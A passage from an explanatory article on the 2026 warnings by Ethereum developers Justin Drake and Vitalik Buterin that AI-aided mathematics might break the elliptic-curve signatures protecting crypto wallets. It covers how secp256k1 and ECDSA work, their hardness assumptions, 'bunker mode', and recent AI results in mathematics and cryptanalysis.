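# Ethereum developers' 2026 warnings that AI could break the cryptography of crypto wallets

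## What does the security of a crypto wallet rest on?

Bitcoin and Ethereum are blockchains, public ledgers of payments that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a bank in charge. A crypto wallet is a program or device for using such a ledger. It stores a secret number, called the private key, rather than the coins themselves. The network carries out a payment only if it comes with a digital signature made from that key. Bitcoin and ordinary Ethereum accounts produce these signatures with the elliptic-curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA).

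In October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned that mathematics done with AI might weaken these signatures before quantum computers do. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that AI laboratories held unpublished results in codebreaking, and official disclosures and a market crash followed. The October warnings concern the possibility of working out a wallet's private key from its public key. The other parts of the system matter here mostly because they determine who gets the chance to try this.

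### From a random number to an address

A wallet starts by picking a random whole number, k, which is its private key. On the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, k can be anything from 1 up to a limit just below 2^256, a 78-digit number. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, software writes the key as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody has to register a key, because two people who pick at random from so large a range will in practice never pick the same number.

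The wallet then calculates a public key from k. For this it needs an elliptic curve, in this case the set of points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + 7 (mod p)

where "mod p" means that after every calculation one keeps only the remainder on division by p, a prime number slightly smaller than 2^256. Certicom Research's *SEC 2* (2010), an industry standard, fixes the equation, the prime and a starting point G, and gives the whole package the name secp256k1. Mathematicians have a rule for "adding" two points on such a curve, and the answer is always another point on the curve. Adding up k copies of G gives the public key, Q:

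Q = kG

This is quick even when k is enormous, because the computer can double repeatedly. To reach 100G, it doubles G six times to get 2G, 4G, 8G, 16G, 32G and 64G, then adds 64G, 32G and 4G together. That takes eight operations instead of 99. For a k of 256 bits, the same method takes a few hundred operations.

Finding k from G and Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. With ordinary numbers, k could be found by division, but nobody has published a comparably simple method for secp256k1. Successive multiples of G jump around the curve in no apparent order, so an observer can't tell at a glance from Q even whether k is large or small.

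Wallets also hide the public key, Q, by hashing it. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets two requirements for a hash function: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. An Ethereum wallet hashes the public key with a function called Keccak-256, keeps the last 20 bytes of the result and writes "0x" in front. Those 42 characters are the address, which the owner can share with anyone. Most Bitcoin addresses are also hashes, made with different hash functions.

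### How the network checks a payment

Suppose Alice wants to send ether, Ethereum's currency, to Bob. *Ethereum accounts* gives the example of Eve, who could broadcast an order to move 5 ether from Alice's account to her own if the network couldn't tell who wrote it. Signatures let the network tell. Alice's wallet hashes her payment order into a short digest, then combines the digest with her private key and a second secret number generated for this order alone. The result is a pair of numbers, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the order, without needing the private key. If Eve alters the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer fits.

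Computers on the Ethereum network calculate the sender's public key from the transaction's signature, because the transaction doesn't include the key separately, and then hash the key to get the sender's address. A counter in each account stops Eve from repeating one of Alice's old transactions by broadcasting it again.

Some Ethereum accounts, called contract accounts, are controlled by a program instead of a private key. They handle a large share of the network's activity. But people generally operate or upgrade these programs by signing from ordinary accounts, so the security of contract accounts often depends on the same mathematics.

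The network has no other way to identify Alice, so it can't distinguish her from someone who has worked out her k. A bank that spots a forged order can usually freeze or reverse it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that blockchains tend to offer no such recourse, so a single forged signature can lead to an irreversible theft. Drake is a co-author of that paper from outside Google Quantum AI, where most of the other authors work.

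### An assumption with a price tag

Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Certicom Research says that solving it "is believed to take" a certain number of operations, and Babbush and colleagues describe the security of most cryptocurrencies as resting on an "assumption". An unproved belief that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem is usually called a hardness assumption. A proof would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Even that would not fully establish the security of wallets. Anyone who can find k can sign, but the proof would leave open whether someone could forge an ECDSA signature without finding k.

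There is no proof that better attacks are impossible, but researchers have long tried and failed to find them. The mathematician Daniel Shanks introduced the first of the modern attacks in 1971. According to *The rho method*, a 2013 page on SafeCurves, a website that assesses elliptic curves, Shanks's method needed at most about twice as many curve additions as the best attacks known in 2013. Researchers spent much of the time in between making each addition faster and spreading the work over many machines.

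These attacks are generic, meaning they work on any elliptic curve. The number of steps they need grows with the square root of the number of possible keys. For secp256k1, SafeCurves puts it at 0.886 times that square root, or about 2^127.8 additions on average, which cryptographers round to 2^128 and call "128 bits of security". John D. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that x bits of security means as much computation as it takes to break the standard cipher AES with a key x bits long, so each extra bit doubles the work. Cook estimates that a brute-force attack on 128 bits would use enough energy to boil all the water on Earth.

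An attacker who could perform 10^18 steps every second would need about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe, to perform 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) steps. That speed is a generous assumption, because the largest supercomputers reach about 10^18 simple arithmetic operations a second, whereas each step here is a curve addition, which involves six multiplications of 256-bit numbers.

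An attacker could in principle get lucky early, but the odds are poor because the chance of success grows with the square of the work done, so it is very small at first. SafeCurves estimated in 2013 that 2^90 additions in a year would have needed hundreds of gigawatts of electricity. By its formula, that effort would have had roughly one chance in 10^23 of finding a given secp256k1 key. Having many targets helps the attacker more. Breaking a million keys takes only about a thousand times as much work as breaking one, although the first key takes as much work as ever. So if breaking one key ever became feasible, each further key would take less work.

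The curve itself might have a weakness that generic attacks don't exploit. Certicom Research offers two curves of this size and rates both at 128 bits of security, comparable to 3072-bit keys in RSA, the older system common on the internet. The designers of one, secp256r1 (also known as P-256), generated its parameters from a random-looking seed. Certicom Research considers such curves extremely unlikely to fall to future special-purpose attacks. The designers of the other, secp256k1, looked for a curve with an extra symmetry that speeds up calculation, and the standard contains no comparable reassurance for it. The choice of secp256k1 was therefore less conservative, but no one has published an attack that makes the symmetry a practical danger.

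The figure of 2^128 measures the work required by the best published classical attack, meaning one that runs on ordinary computers. If someone finds a faster algorithm, every wallet immediately becomes less secure, even though the wallets, the keys and the published figure stay the same. This concern has been more than theoretical since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography. The companies did not identify the cryptography in the statement, and neither is publishing its methods.

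### When a public key becomes visible

An attacker needs the public key Q to solve Q = kG, and the address doesn't reveal Q because it is only a hash. If an Ethereum account has received money but never sent any, outsiders see only its address. An address that has never signed anything is called a fresh address. Someone could still try private keys until one produced the right address, but an address has 160 bits, so this would take about 2^160 attempts, about four billion times as many as the 2^128 needed to attack a visible public key.

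The first payment out of the account ends this protection, because it puts a signature on the blockchain from which anyone can calculate the public key. The owner cannot undo this exposure. Some websites also ask users to log in by signing a message with their Ethereum account, and whoever receives that signature can calculate the public key too.

This matters more in Ethereum than in Bitcoin because an Ethereum account works like a bank account. When Alice pays Bob, the rest of her ether and her other tokens stay at the same address, under the same key. People use one account for years, so nearly all of an active user's funds are held under a public key that the user exposed with the first payment.

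Bitcoin works more like cash. A wallet holds separate sums at separate addresses, and when it spends one, it spends the whole sum and gets change back. It can send the change to a new address whose public key nobody has seen. A careful user can therefore keep making payments while hashes hide the public keys for the remaining money. Many users reuse addresses, however, and in Bitcoin's early days a common type of payment, pay-to-public-key, put the public key on the blockchain unhashed. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin in that form.

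Even a careful user has to reveal their public key to make a payment. The key and signature are then exposed until the network records the payment, which takes about ten minutes on average in Bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues call an attack during this window an "on-spend" attack, and one on a key that was already exposed an "at-rest" attack. They have quantum computers in mind, but the distinction holds for any method. A fresh address protects well against an attack that takes a month per key, because that attack threatens only keys that stay exposed for a month or more. If an attack takes five minutes, the protection ends as soon as the owner tries to spend the money.

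### Four dangers that headlines run together

A report that "crypto has been hacked" or that "encryption is broken" may refer to any of four quite different events. (The word "encryption" is already misleading. A wallet's signature proves who gave an order, and the order itself is there for all to read.)

By far the most familiar kind of theft doesn't involve breaking the mathematics. A thief tricks an owner into typing a private key into a fake website, predicts the output of a wallet's random number generator, or exploits a bug in a contract. NIST states in its standard that the security of a signature system depends on keeping the private key secret, and that following the standard does not make a particular product secure. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, notes many real-world failures of elliptic-curve cryptography, and adds that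 the alternatives have had even more. Bernstein and Lange, in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, consider both programmers' mistakes in using curves and attacks on the discrete logarithm itself. Such failures can ruin the people affected, but they are limited to users of the faulty product, and a software update or a new key usually deals with the fault.

A classical attack on the mathematics would be a better algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem, running on computers that exist today. Drake and Buterin warned about this kind of attack. No update to a wallet's code would help, because the code would already be working as designed, and every exposed public key on the curve would be at risk at once. The damage would depend on how much better the algorithm was. Cook notes that cryptographers call a system "broken" when it gives less security than they had believed, even if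 it is still hard to break. An algorithm that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^60 would let thieves empty wallets, but a cut to 2^110 would be of no practical use to them, even though it would be a major mathematical result.

A quantum computer could also break wallet keys, though none large enough exists yet. In the 1990s, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. The same algorithm factors large numbers into primes, which would break RSA, whose security rests on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer could break them. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit key in minutes. That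 is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Existing machines have a few thousand error-prone qubits, according to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, another page of Ethereum's documentation. Outsiders can at least follow progress toward a large enough quantum computer, whereas a new classical algorithm would need no new hardware for them to track.

An attack on a hash function would find inputs that produce a given hash, or pairs of inputs with the same hash, far faster than trial and error. Hash functions lack the structure that makes elliptic curves convenient, points that can be added together, and Shor's algorithm does not apply to them. Quantum computers weaken hash functions without breaking them. A thief who learned to reverse Keccak-256 could get from a fresh address to a public key, but would still have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. However, blockchains use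 hashes for much more than addresses, including the links that hold the ledger together, so a thorough break would do damage well beyond wallets.

### Ethereum's other curves, and the candidates to replace them

ECDSA protects Ethereum's accounts, but the network also depends on elliptic curves in two other places, which would need replacing too. The first is the BLS signatures that validators use to sign their votes. Validators are participants who deposit ether and vote on which transactions enter the ledger. BLS lets the network merge many signatures into one short one, and with hundreds of thousands of validators, the network could not easily do without this. The second is KZG commitments, short mathematical fingerprints of large batches of data. They let the network confirm that the data is available without every computer downloading all of it. The batches come mainly from rollups,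 separate networks that process transactions cheaply and post the results to Ethereum.

Both tools use a different curve from secp256k1, but they too fail if discrete logarithms become easy to compute. Ethereum's documentation may understate the risk to KZG, which depends on a secret that many contributors created jointly and then discarded. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* describes this arrangement as secure even against a quantum computer that tries to reconstruct the secret afterwards, but Babbush and colleagues list Ethereum's handling of data availability among its quantum vulnerabilities.

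The replacements under discussion are post-quantum schemes, designed to run on ordinary computers and resist quantum attacks. NIST approved three such standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are lattice-based, meaning they rest on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Like the discrete logarithm, these problems are assumed to be hard because attacks have failed, but their hardness has not been proved. The third, SLH-DSA, is a hash-based signature scheme whose security needs only a hash function that nobody can reverse or find collisions in.

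## What did Justin Drake and Vitalik Buterin warn of in October 2026?

On 7 October 2026, Justin Drake wrote on X that it was "reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", the day a quantum computer first becomes able to break wallet signatures. He had in mind a classical attack found with the help of AI, and said that in the worst case the break could come "in months not years". Later that day, Vitalik Buterin agreed in a post that the risk was real, but advised against rushing to move money. He also expected trouble for some of the cryptography that could replace ECDSA.

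Drake is a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the network, and has been helping to plan Ethereum's move to post-quantum cryptography. Buterin proposed Ethereum in 2013 and is still its best-known developer. Neither can change the network's rules alone, but both have a large audience. Drake's post drew millions of views, according to *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026).

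### What Drake meant by "breaks"

*Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) reports that Drake had in mind a break that would let an attacker recover a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

Cryptographers usually require much less than Drake does before they call a scheme broken. A week has about 600,000 seconds, so even a machine that performed 10^18 curve additions a second, which no existing machine can do, would complete only about 2^79 of them. The best published attack on secp256k1 needs about 2^128. A break in Drake's sense therefore requires an algorithm at least 2^49 times faster than any published, a factor of more than 500 trillion.

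On the other hand, an attack that takes a week per key threatens only public keys that stay exposed for days, not payments on their way to the ledger. Drake's proposed precaution, which he called "bunker mode," fits this threat. Holders would keep funds at fresh addresses and, after any payment, move the remainder to a new one. He wanted the largest holders to go first and, by Wise's account, named Binance, Robinhood, Bitbank, Bitfinex and Tether. Drake wrote that "exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography," Ethereum developers' term for cryptography that leaves little mathematical structure for AI to exploit.

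Drake's sentence also gives two very different time limits, "before qday" and "months". In an interview earlier in 2026, he had treated 2032 as Ethereum's deadline for being ready for quantum computers. If Q-day comes around then, an AI-aided break in 2030 would still come "before qday". The "months" apply only to the worst case, the earliest date he thought worth preparing for. He could consistently think a break within months was unlikely but still want people to prepare for one.

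### Where Buterin agreed and where he differed

Buterin began his post, "I don't recommend anyone scramble to move their funds to new wallets today." He said people should take the risks from "AI-accelerated math" seriously and reduce their dependence on cryptography that AI might weaken or that quantum computers would break. In *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, Ishtiaque (2026) describes the warning as covering encrypted communications as well as blockchains.

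The two men disagreed mostly about the cost and risk of moving funds. Even a small chance of losing everything is a good reason to move them if doing so is cheap and safe, but Buterin did not think it was either. Stone reports Buterin saying that he has lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. On that view, an owner who hurries to a new wallet takes on a familiar risk today to avoid an uncertain one later. Buterin's advice also suited a different audience, because reducing a network's exposure to vulnerable cryptography is a job for the people who design it, whereas a holder can adopt bunker mode in an afternoon.

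Buterin went further than Drake on lattices, the basis of two of the three post-quantum standards that NIST approved in 2024. He expected their concrete security to take "serious hits" from AI mathematics within two years. Concrete security is the amount of work the best known attack needs to break keys of a particular size, such as 2^128 steps for secp256k1. A scheme can lose some of it and remain usable, because designers can often restore the margin with longer keys, so Buterin was not predicting that lattice-based cryptography would collapse. But if he is right, a blockchain that adopts lattice-based signatures to protect against quantum computers may soon have to enlarge its keys or switch again.

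This was a firmer statement than Drake's about ECDSA. Buterin said what he expected to happen, while Drake named a possibility to prepare for.

Buterin also had the recent example of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a defence against quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in the scheme. Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked for about 60 hours, largely on its own, and found a hidden symmetry that experts had missed in two years of review. With this weakness, an attacker could find a secret key for HAWK's smallest test version in about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, which reduced an impractical attack to a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

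The HAWK result shows that an AI model can sharply reduce the concrete security of a lattice scheme with about $100,000 of computing. It is weaker evidence about the two approved standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because HAWK rests on a different lattice problem that researchers have studied for less time. The finding did not by itself weaken either standard.

### The mathematics behind the warning

Drake was concerned by how fast AI was advancing in mathematics generally. The HAWK result was one of several that summer. At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that, in its words, "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It said each solution cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that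 much on without solving them.

Five weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's solution to a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the solution to each since 2000. The system proved that the flow can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which the equations cease to describe a smooth flow. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

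OpenAI started with about 100 agents and had as many as 10,000 running at once, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), though news reports often summed up the effort as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. An agent is a copy of the model that works on a task by itself and exchanges messages with other copies. The 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents on 1 September to the solution on 5 September, according to OpenAI's own account, which Simon Willison quotes at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

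The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text) on Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost an outside customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices, though OpenAI's own cost for the internal model is unknown.

OpenAI had set the system to work on all six Millennium problems then unsolved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to only one. The other five included P versus NP, which bears most directly on cryptography. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A private key is easy to check against its public key, so if the answer were yes, an efficient way to find private keys would exist in principle.

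OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. One rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of both companies' models. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations, a related problem. Willison wondered whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead a competitor to spend millions of dollars trying to find one first. If so, a rumour that someone has broken a cryptographic scheme could be dangerous even if the method stays secret.

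OpenAI's next release came on 6 October, the day before Drake's post. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced "a broad range of new mathematical results" from the same internal model. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The announcement gave no total, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If each group stands for one solved problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

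These results took far less effort than Navier–Stokes. The average one used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The October collection may have been more relevant to Drake's worry than the success of a very large effort on one famous prize problem, because it suggested that a company could try thousands of open problems with little computing on each and keep whatever worked, without knowing beforehand which could be solved.

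None of the October papers was about cryptography. Birch, who counts 376 of them, found the gap conspicuous and passed on a report that large AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. The reason for the gap was unclear in October. OpenAI might not have given the model any cryptographic problems, the model might have failed to solve them, or the company might have withheld results.

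### What they had said earlier in the year

Until October, Drake was better known for warning about quantum computers. In March he co-authored a paper with Babbush and colleagues about an attack that uses a known algorithm but requires a quantum computer nobody has built yet. The October warning concerns an undiscovered algorithm that would run on existing machines. The March paper's estimate of the qubits needed therefore does not support the October warning, although both concern the same keys.

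Drake had been thinking about AI for some time before the October post, though Wise describes the post as an escalation of his rhetoric, and its timescale was alarming. The podcast site Zeno.FM lists a long interview he gave months earlier that includes a segment on "Post-quantum, post-AI cryptography". In that interview he gave 2029 as his target for making Ethereum fully secure against quantum computers.

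Others had also made the case publicly. On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI-powered mathematics might break it.

Buterin had sounded more optimistic in September, when he argued that AI would help defenders by formally verifying software. This means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, for instance that a contract never pays depositors more than their balance. The technique is old, but the proofs take so much expert labour that few projects attempt them. If AI writes the proofs, developers can find and remove many bugs before a thief can exploit them.

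Buterin's October warning did not contradict what he had said weeks earlier. His September statement was about bugs, where a program departs from its design, while the October warning was about the mathematics that the design relies on. Even a fully verified wallet would give no protection against a thief who had calculated the owner's private key, though the proof about the wallet's code would still be correct.

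Both statements also rest on AI's ability to write long, computer-checked proofs. A model with this ability can prove that a program is correct, but it may also discover a structure that makes a supposedly hard problem easier. In software, this tends to favour the defender, who can repair a fault once the model has found it. But if a problem that cryptography relies on turns out to be easier than assumed, the only repair is to replace the cryptography, which is slow on a blockchain.

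### "Could" and "will"

Some of the coverage overstated Drake's warning. Wise wrote that he had predicted AI "will" break elliptic-curve cryptography within months, and that he saw the breakthrough as "essentially inevitable". Drake had called it reasonable to brace for the possibility, and he gave months as the worst case. Stone and Ishtiaque both used "could", which is closer to what Drake and Buterin wrote.

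Drake's tone probably encouraged the stronger reading. His wording was careful, but he was asking some of the largest companies in the industry to move their customers' money at once, under a name that brings air raids to mind. The recommendation would make sense even if the danger were quite unlikely, provided that moving the money is as small a burden as Drake seems to have thought. But a reader might reasonably assume that someone who recommends so drastic a step thinks the danger is likely.

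Drake and Buterin both said that AI was improving at mathematics fast enough for holders or designers to start preparing. Neither reported a working attack, or any sign that the discrete logarithm problem on secp256k1 had become easier, and Stone found on 24 October that nobody had demonstrated an attack. Drake was not predicting that hash functions would fail either, since bunker mode protects money only while they remain secure.

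Buterin shared the worry but told people not to rush. Stone's article accurately describes him both ways, first under "the pushback" and later among the "serious people" who are worried.

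## Why might AI mathematics threaten elliptic curves before hashes?

Bunker mode puts an elliptic curve behind a hash function, so it helps only if the curve is likelier to fail than the hash. Drake's reasons for expecting that amount to an argument of roughly this shape:

1. Elliptic curves have a rich algebraic structure, and attackers can exploit structure.
2. Designers of hash functions try to leave as little structure as possible.
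3. AI has recently overturned mathematical beliefs that had stood for decades.
4. So AI may soon find a classical attack on elliptic curves, and will probably do so before it finds one on hash functions.

The conclusion covers both order (curves before hashes) and timing (soon). The contrast between curves and hashes can support only the order. The timing depends on how good AI has become at this kind of mathematics, and the public evidence for that is much weaker. Drake has continued to assert both. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reported that he had again warned of non-quantum weaknesses in blockchains that rely on algebraic systems.

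### What structure gives an attacker

Structure here means rules of calculation that hold for any numbers. Anyone who sees Alice's public key, Q = kG, can add G to it to get the public key for k + 1, or double it to get the one for 2k, without knowing k. ECDSA needs these rules because the network checks a signature by testing whether an equation between points holds, but an attacker can use them too.

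With a good hash function, by contrast, knowing the hash of k doesn't help calculate the hash of k + 1. If one bit of the input to Keccak-256 changes, about half of the output bits flip, in a pattern that looks random.

Theorists have long taken seriously the possibility that structured problems are all easy while hashes stay secure. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which problems are hard. In one of them, Minicrypt, functions that are hard to reverse exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Elliptic-curve cryptography would fail in that world, but digital signatures would still be possible because cryptographers can build them from hash functions alone.

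Nobody has ruled out Minicrypt. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, raised the possibility in July 2026, in a passage that Willison reposted. Green thought AI was getting good at cryptanalysis, the study of breaking cryptography, at an ideal time because the world is already choosing new algorithms. He made two exceptions, which were if AI undermines every hard problem "or we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt".

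Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase and a professor at Bar-Ilan University, rejects the claim that elliptic curves are more vulnerable than hashes. Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, quotes him as saying that "historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves."

He is right, judging by past attacks. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found collisions in MD5, then one of the most widely used hash functions, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one in its successor, SHA-1. Designers had meant both functions to have no exploitable structure, but cryptanalysts found some. No comparable attack has succeeded against a standard elliptic curve.

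But those were collisions, for which the attacker can choose both inputs. A thief who wanted the public key behind a fresh address would have to reverse the hash, and nobody has published a practical way to do that even for MD5. Lindell's history is a good reason not to treat hash functions as unbreakable, but it is a weaker objection to how bunker mode uses them.

Hash functions are also easier to strengthen. Keccak scrambles its input in 24 rounds, and published collision attacks get through only about a quarter of them. If attacks improved, designers could add rounds. The only similar adjustment for an elliptic curve is a longer key, which may not help against an attack that exploits the curve's structure. However, the argument from structure is weaker for some recent hash functions, such as Poseidon, than for Keccak, because they were deliberately given a simple algebraic description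 to make them convenient inside cryptographic proofs.

### Attacks on RSA, and on some curves

RSA is the best example of how mathematical structure can help attackers. In 1977 its inventors challenged the readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, and one of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in eight months, finishing in April 1994. Computers had become much faster, but most of the difference came from better algorithms.

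The older form of the discrete logarithm problem, which uses whole numbers instead of points on a curve, weakened in much the same way. In both cases the fast attacks depend on breaking whole numbers into small primes, but points on an elliptic curve have no known counterpart to small primes. Victor Miller pointed to this difference in 1985, when he and Neal Koblitz independently proposed using elliptic curves in cryptography.

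Key lengths are one measure of the damage. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook calculates that an 862-bit RSA key provides about 74 bits of security. An elliptic-curve key needs only about 148 bits to reach that level, because the number of steps in the best attack on it is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. The gap widens at higher security levels.

Researchers have already broken some types of elliptic curve. In the early 1990s, Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone showed how to convert the discrete logarithm problem on one family, the supersingular curves, into an ordinary discrete logarithm problem, where faster methods apply. Cryptographers then looked for curves that resist this conversion, and Atsuko Miyaji proposed one such type, called anomalous curves. Around 1997, three groups of researchers independently found that solving discrete logarithms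 on anomalous curves takes hardly more work than using the system normally.

Standards now exclude both families, and secp256k1 belongs to neither. Researchers later found shortcuts for some curves over other kinds of number systems, but no comparable classical shortcut is public for curves like secp256k1, whose coordinates are integers modulo a single large prime. The known symmetries of secp256k1 make an attack about 2.4 times faster, which reduces its security by just over one bit.

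The public record therefore supports the claim that structure is a risk, but only in general terms. Every family of curves that has been broken had a special feature that could be identified afterwards, and mathematicians have spent 40 years looking for such a feature in the remaining curves. Since Bitcoin started in 2009, anyone who found one could also have used it to steal a great deal of money.

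### What Shoup proved

Victor Shoup's *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (1997) proved that no generic algorithm can solve the discrete logarithm problem much faster than the best known attacks, which take square-root time. This does not settle the matter, because the proof covers only generic algorithms, meaning those that work equally well in any group. A group is a collection of objects that one can add and subtract by the usual rules.

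To make this precise, Shoup imagined an algorithm that is never given the points themselves. It gets a random label for G and another for Q, and it can request the label of the sum or difference of any two points whose labels it already has. Every point it obtains has the form aG + bQ, for whole numbers a and b that it can compute. Since Q = kG, that point equals (a + bk)G.

The labels are random, so the algorithm learns something about k only when two different combinations turn out to have the same label. That requires

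a + bk = a′ + b′k (mod n)

where n is the number of points in the group. For secp256k1, n is a prime close to 2^256, and because it is prime, at most one value of k satisfies the equation for any two different combinations. An algorithm that has collected m labels has about m²/2 pairs to compare, so at most about m²/2 of the n possible keys could produce a match. Apart from a lucky guess at the end, its chance of success is therefore at most about

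m² / 2n

After 2^100 steps the chance is 2^200 / 2^257, or about one in 10^17. It becomes substantial only when m nears 2^128. Unlike the security of ECDSA, this result is proved without any hardness assumption.

Shoup's bound leaves open, though, whether an algorithm could do better by looking at the points. Consider a clock with n hours, where G is one o'clock and "adding" means moving the hand forward. As far as addition goes, this clock and the points of secp256k1 are the same group, so the bound applies to both when an algorithm is given only random labels for the elements. But an algorithm given the actual positions on the clock can read k directly, since k steps of one hour bring the hand to k o'clock.

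Shoup's theorem covers the groups used in ordinary discrete logarithms and anomalous curves, but attacks on both escape its bound by using how the group elements are represented. The theorem implies that a fast classical attack on secp256k1 would similarly have to use the coordinates x and y, so improving the existing methods will never be enough. Nobody has proved whether secp256k1's coordinates contain anything useful to an attacker.

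### Erosion and collapse

Even a real advance in the mathematics might leave wallets safe, because the present margin is so large. Here is how long different amounts of work would take at the same generous speed as before:

| Steps needed | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^110 | 41 million years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^90 | 39 years |
| 2^80 | 2 weeks |
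| 2^60 | 1 second |

An attack that needed 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster than the best one now public, but it would still take 40,000 years, too long to be useful to a thief. Making it about a million times faster again, at 2^80 steps, would cut the time to two weeks.

RSA users have dealt with gradual erosion several times by lengthening their keys. In a collapse, the work of breaking a key hardly grows with its length, so no practical length is safe. Drake defines a break as recovering a private key in about a week, which either a collapse or enough erosion could make possible.

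Claude's attack on HAWK removed 26 of the 64 bits of security from the scheme's smallest version. Removing 26 bits from secp256k1 would leave 2^102 steps, or about 160,000 years at the same speed. Shrinking the exponent in the same proportion as HAWK's would leave 2^76 steps, which would take less than a day. There is no reason to think that either will happen, but newspapers would probably report both in the same words, so readers have to ask which kind of improvement a headline describes.

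Security can also erode quickly. In 2013, a series of discoveries within a few months made discrete logarithms much easier to compute in certain number systems. The security of some supersingular curves depended on this being hard. In 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel showed that one such curve, which its designers had rated at 128 bits of security, had about 59. Wallets never used curves of this kind, and the family had been under suspicion since the 1990s. Still, in 2012 that curve had the same 128-bit rating that secp256k1 has today.

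### What AI had done by November 2026

Birch looked for evidence that AI had made progress on the mathematics behind everyday cryptography, and concluded in October that there was "some, but not yet where it matters most." This was still true in mid-November.

The result that sounded most relevant to ECDSA had the least to do with breaking it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the random-looking seeds behind secp256r1 and NIST's other elliptic curves. According to Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for an explanation of the seeds, they came from the NSA's Jerry Solinas in 1997, and the designers hashed each one to derive the parameters. Nobody could say how Solinas had picked them, so some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve that it secretly knew how to break.

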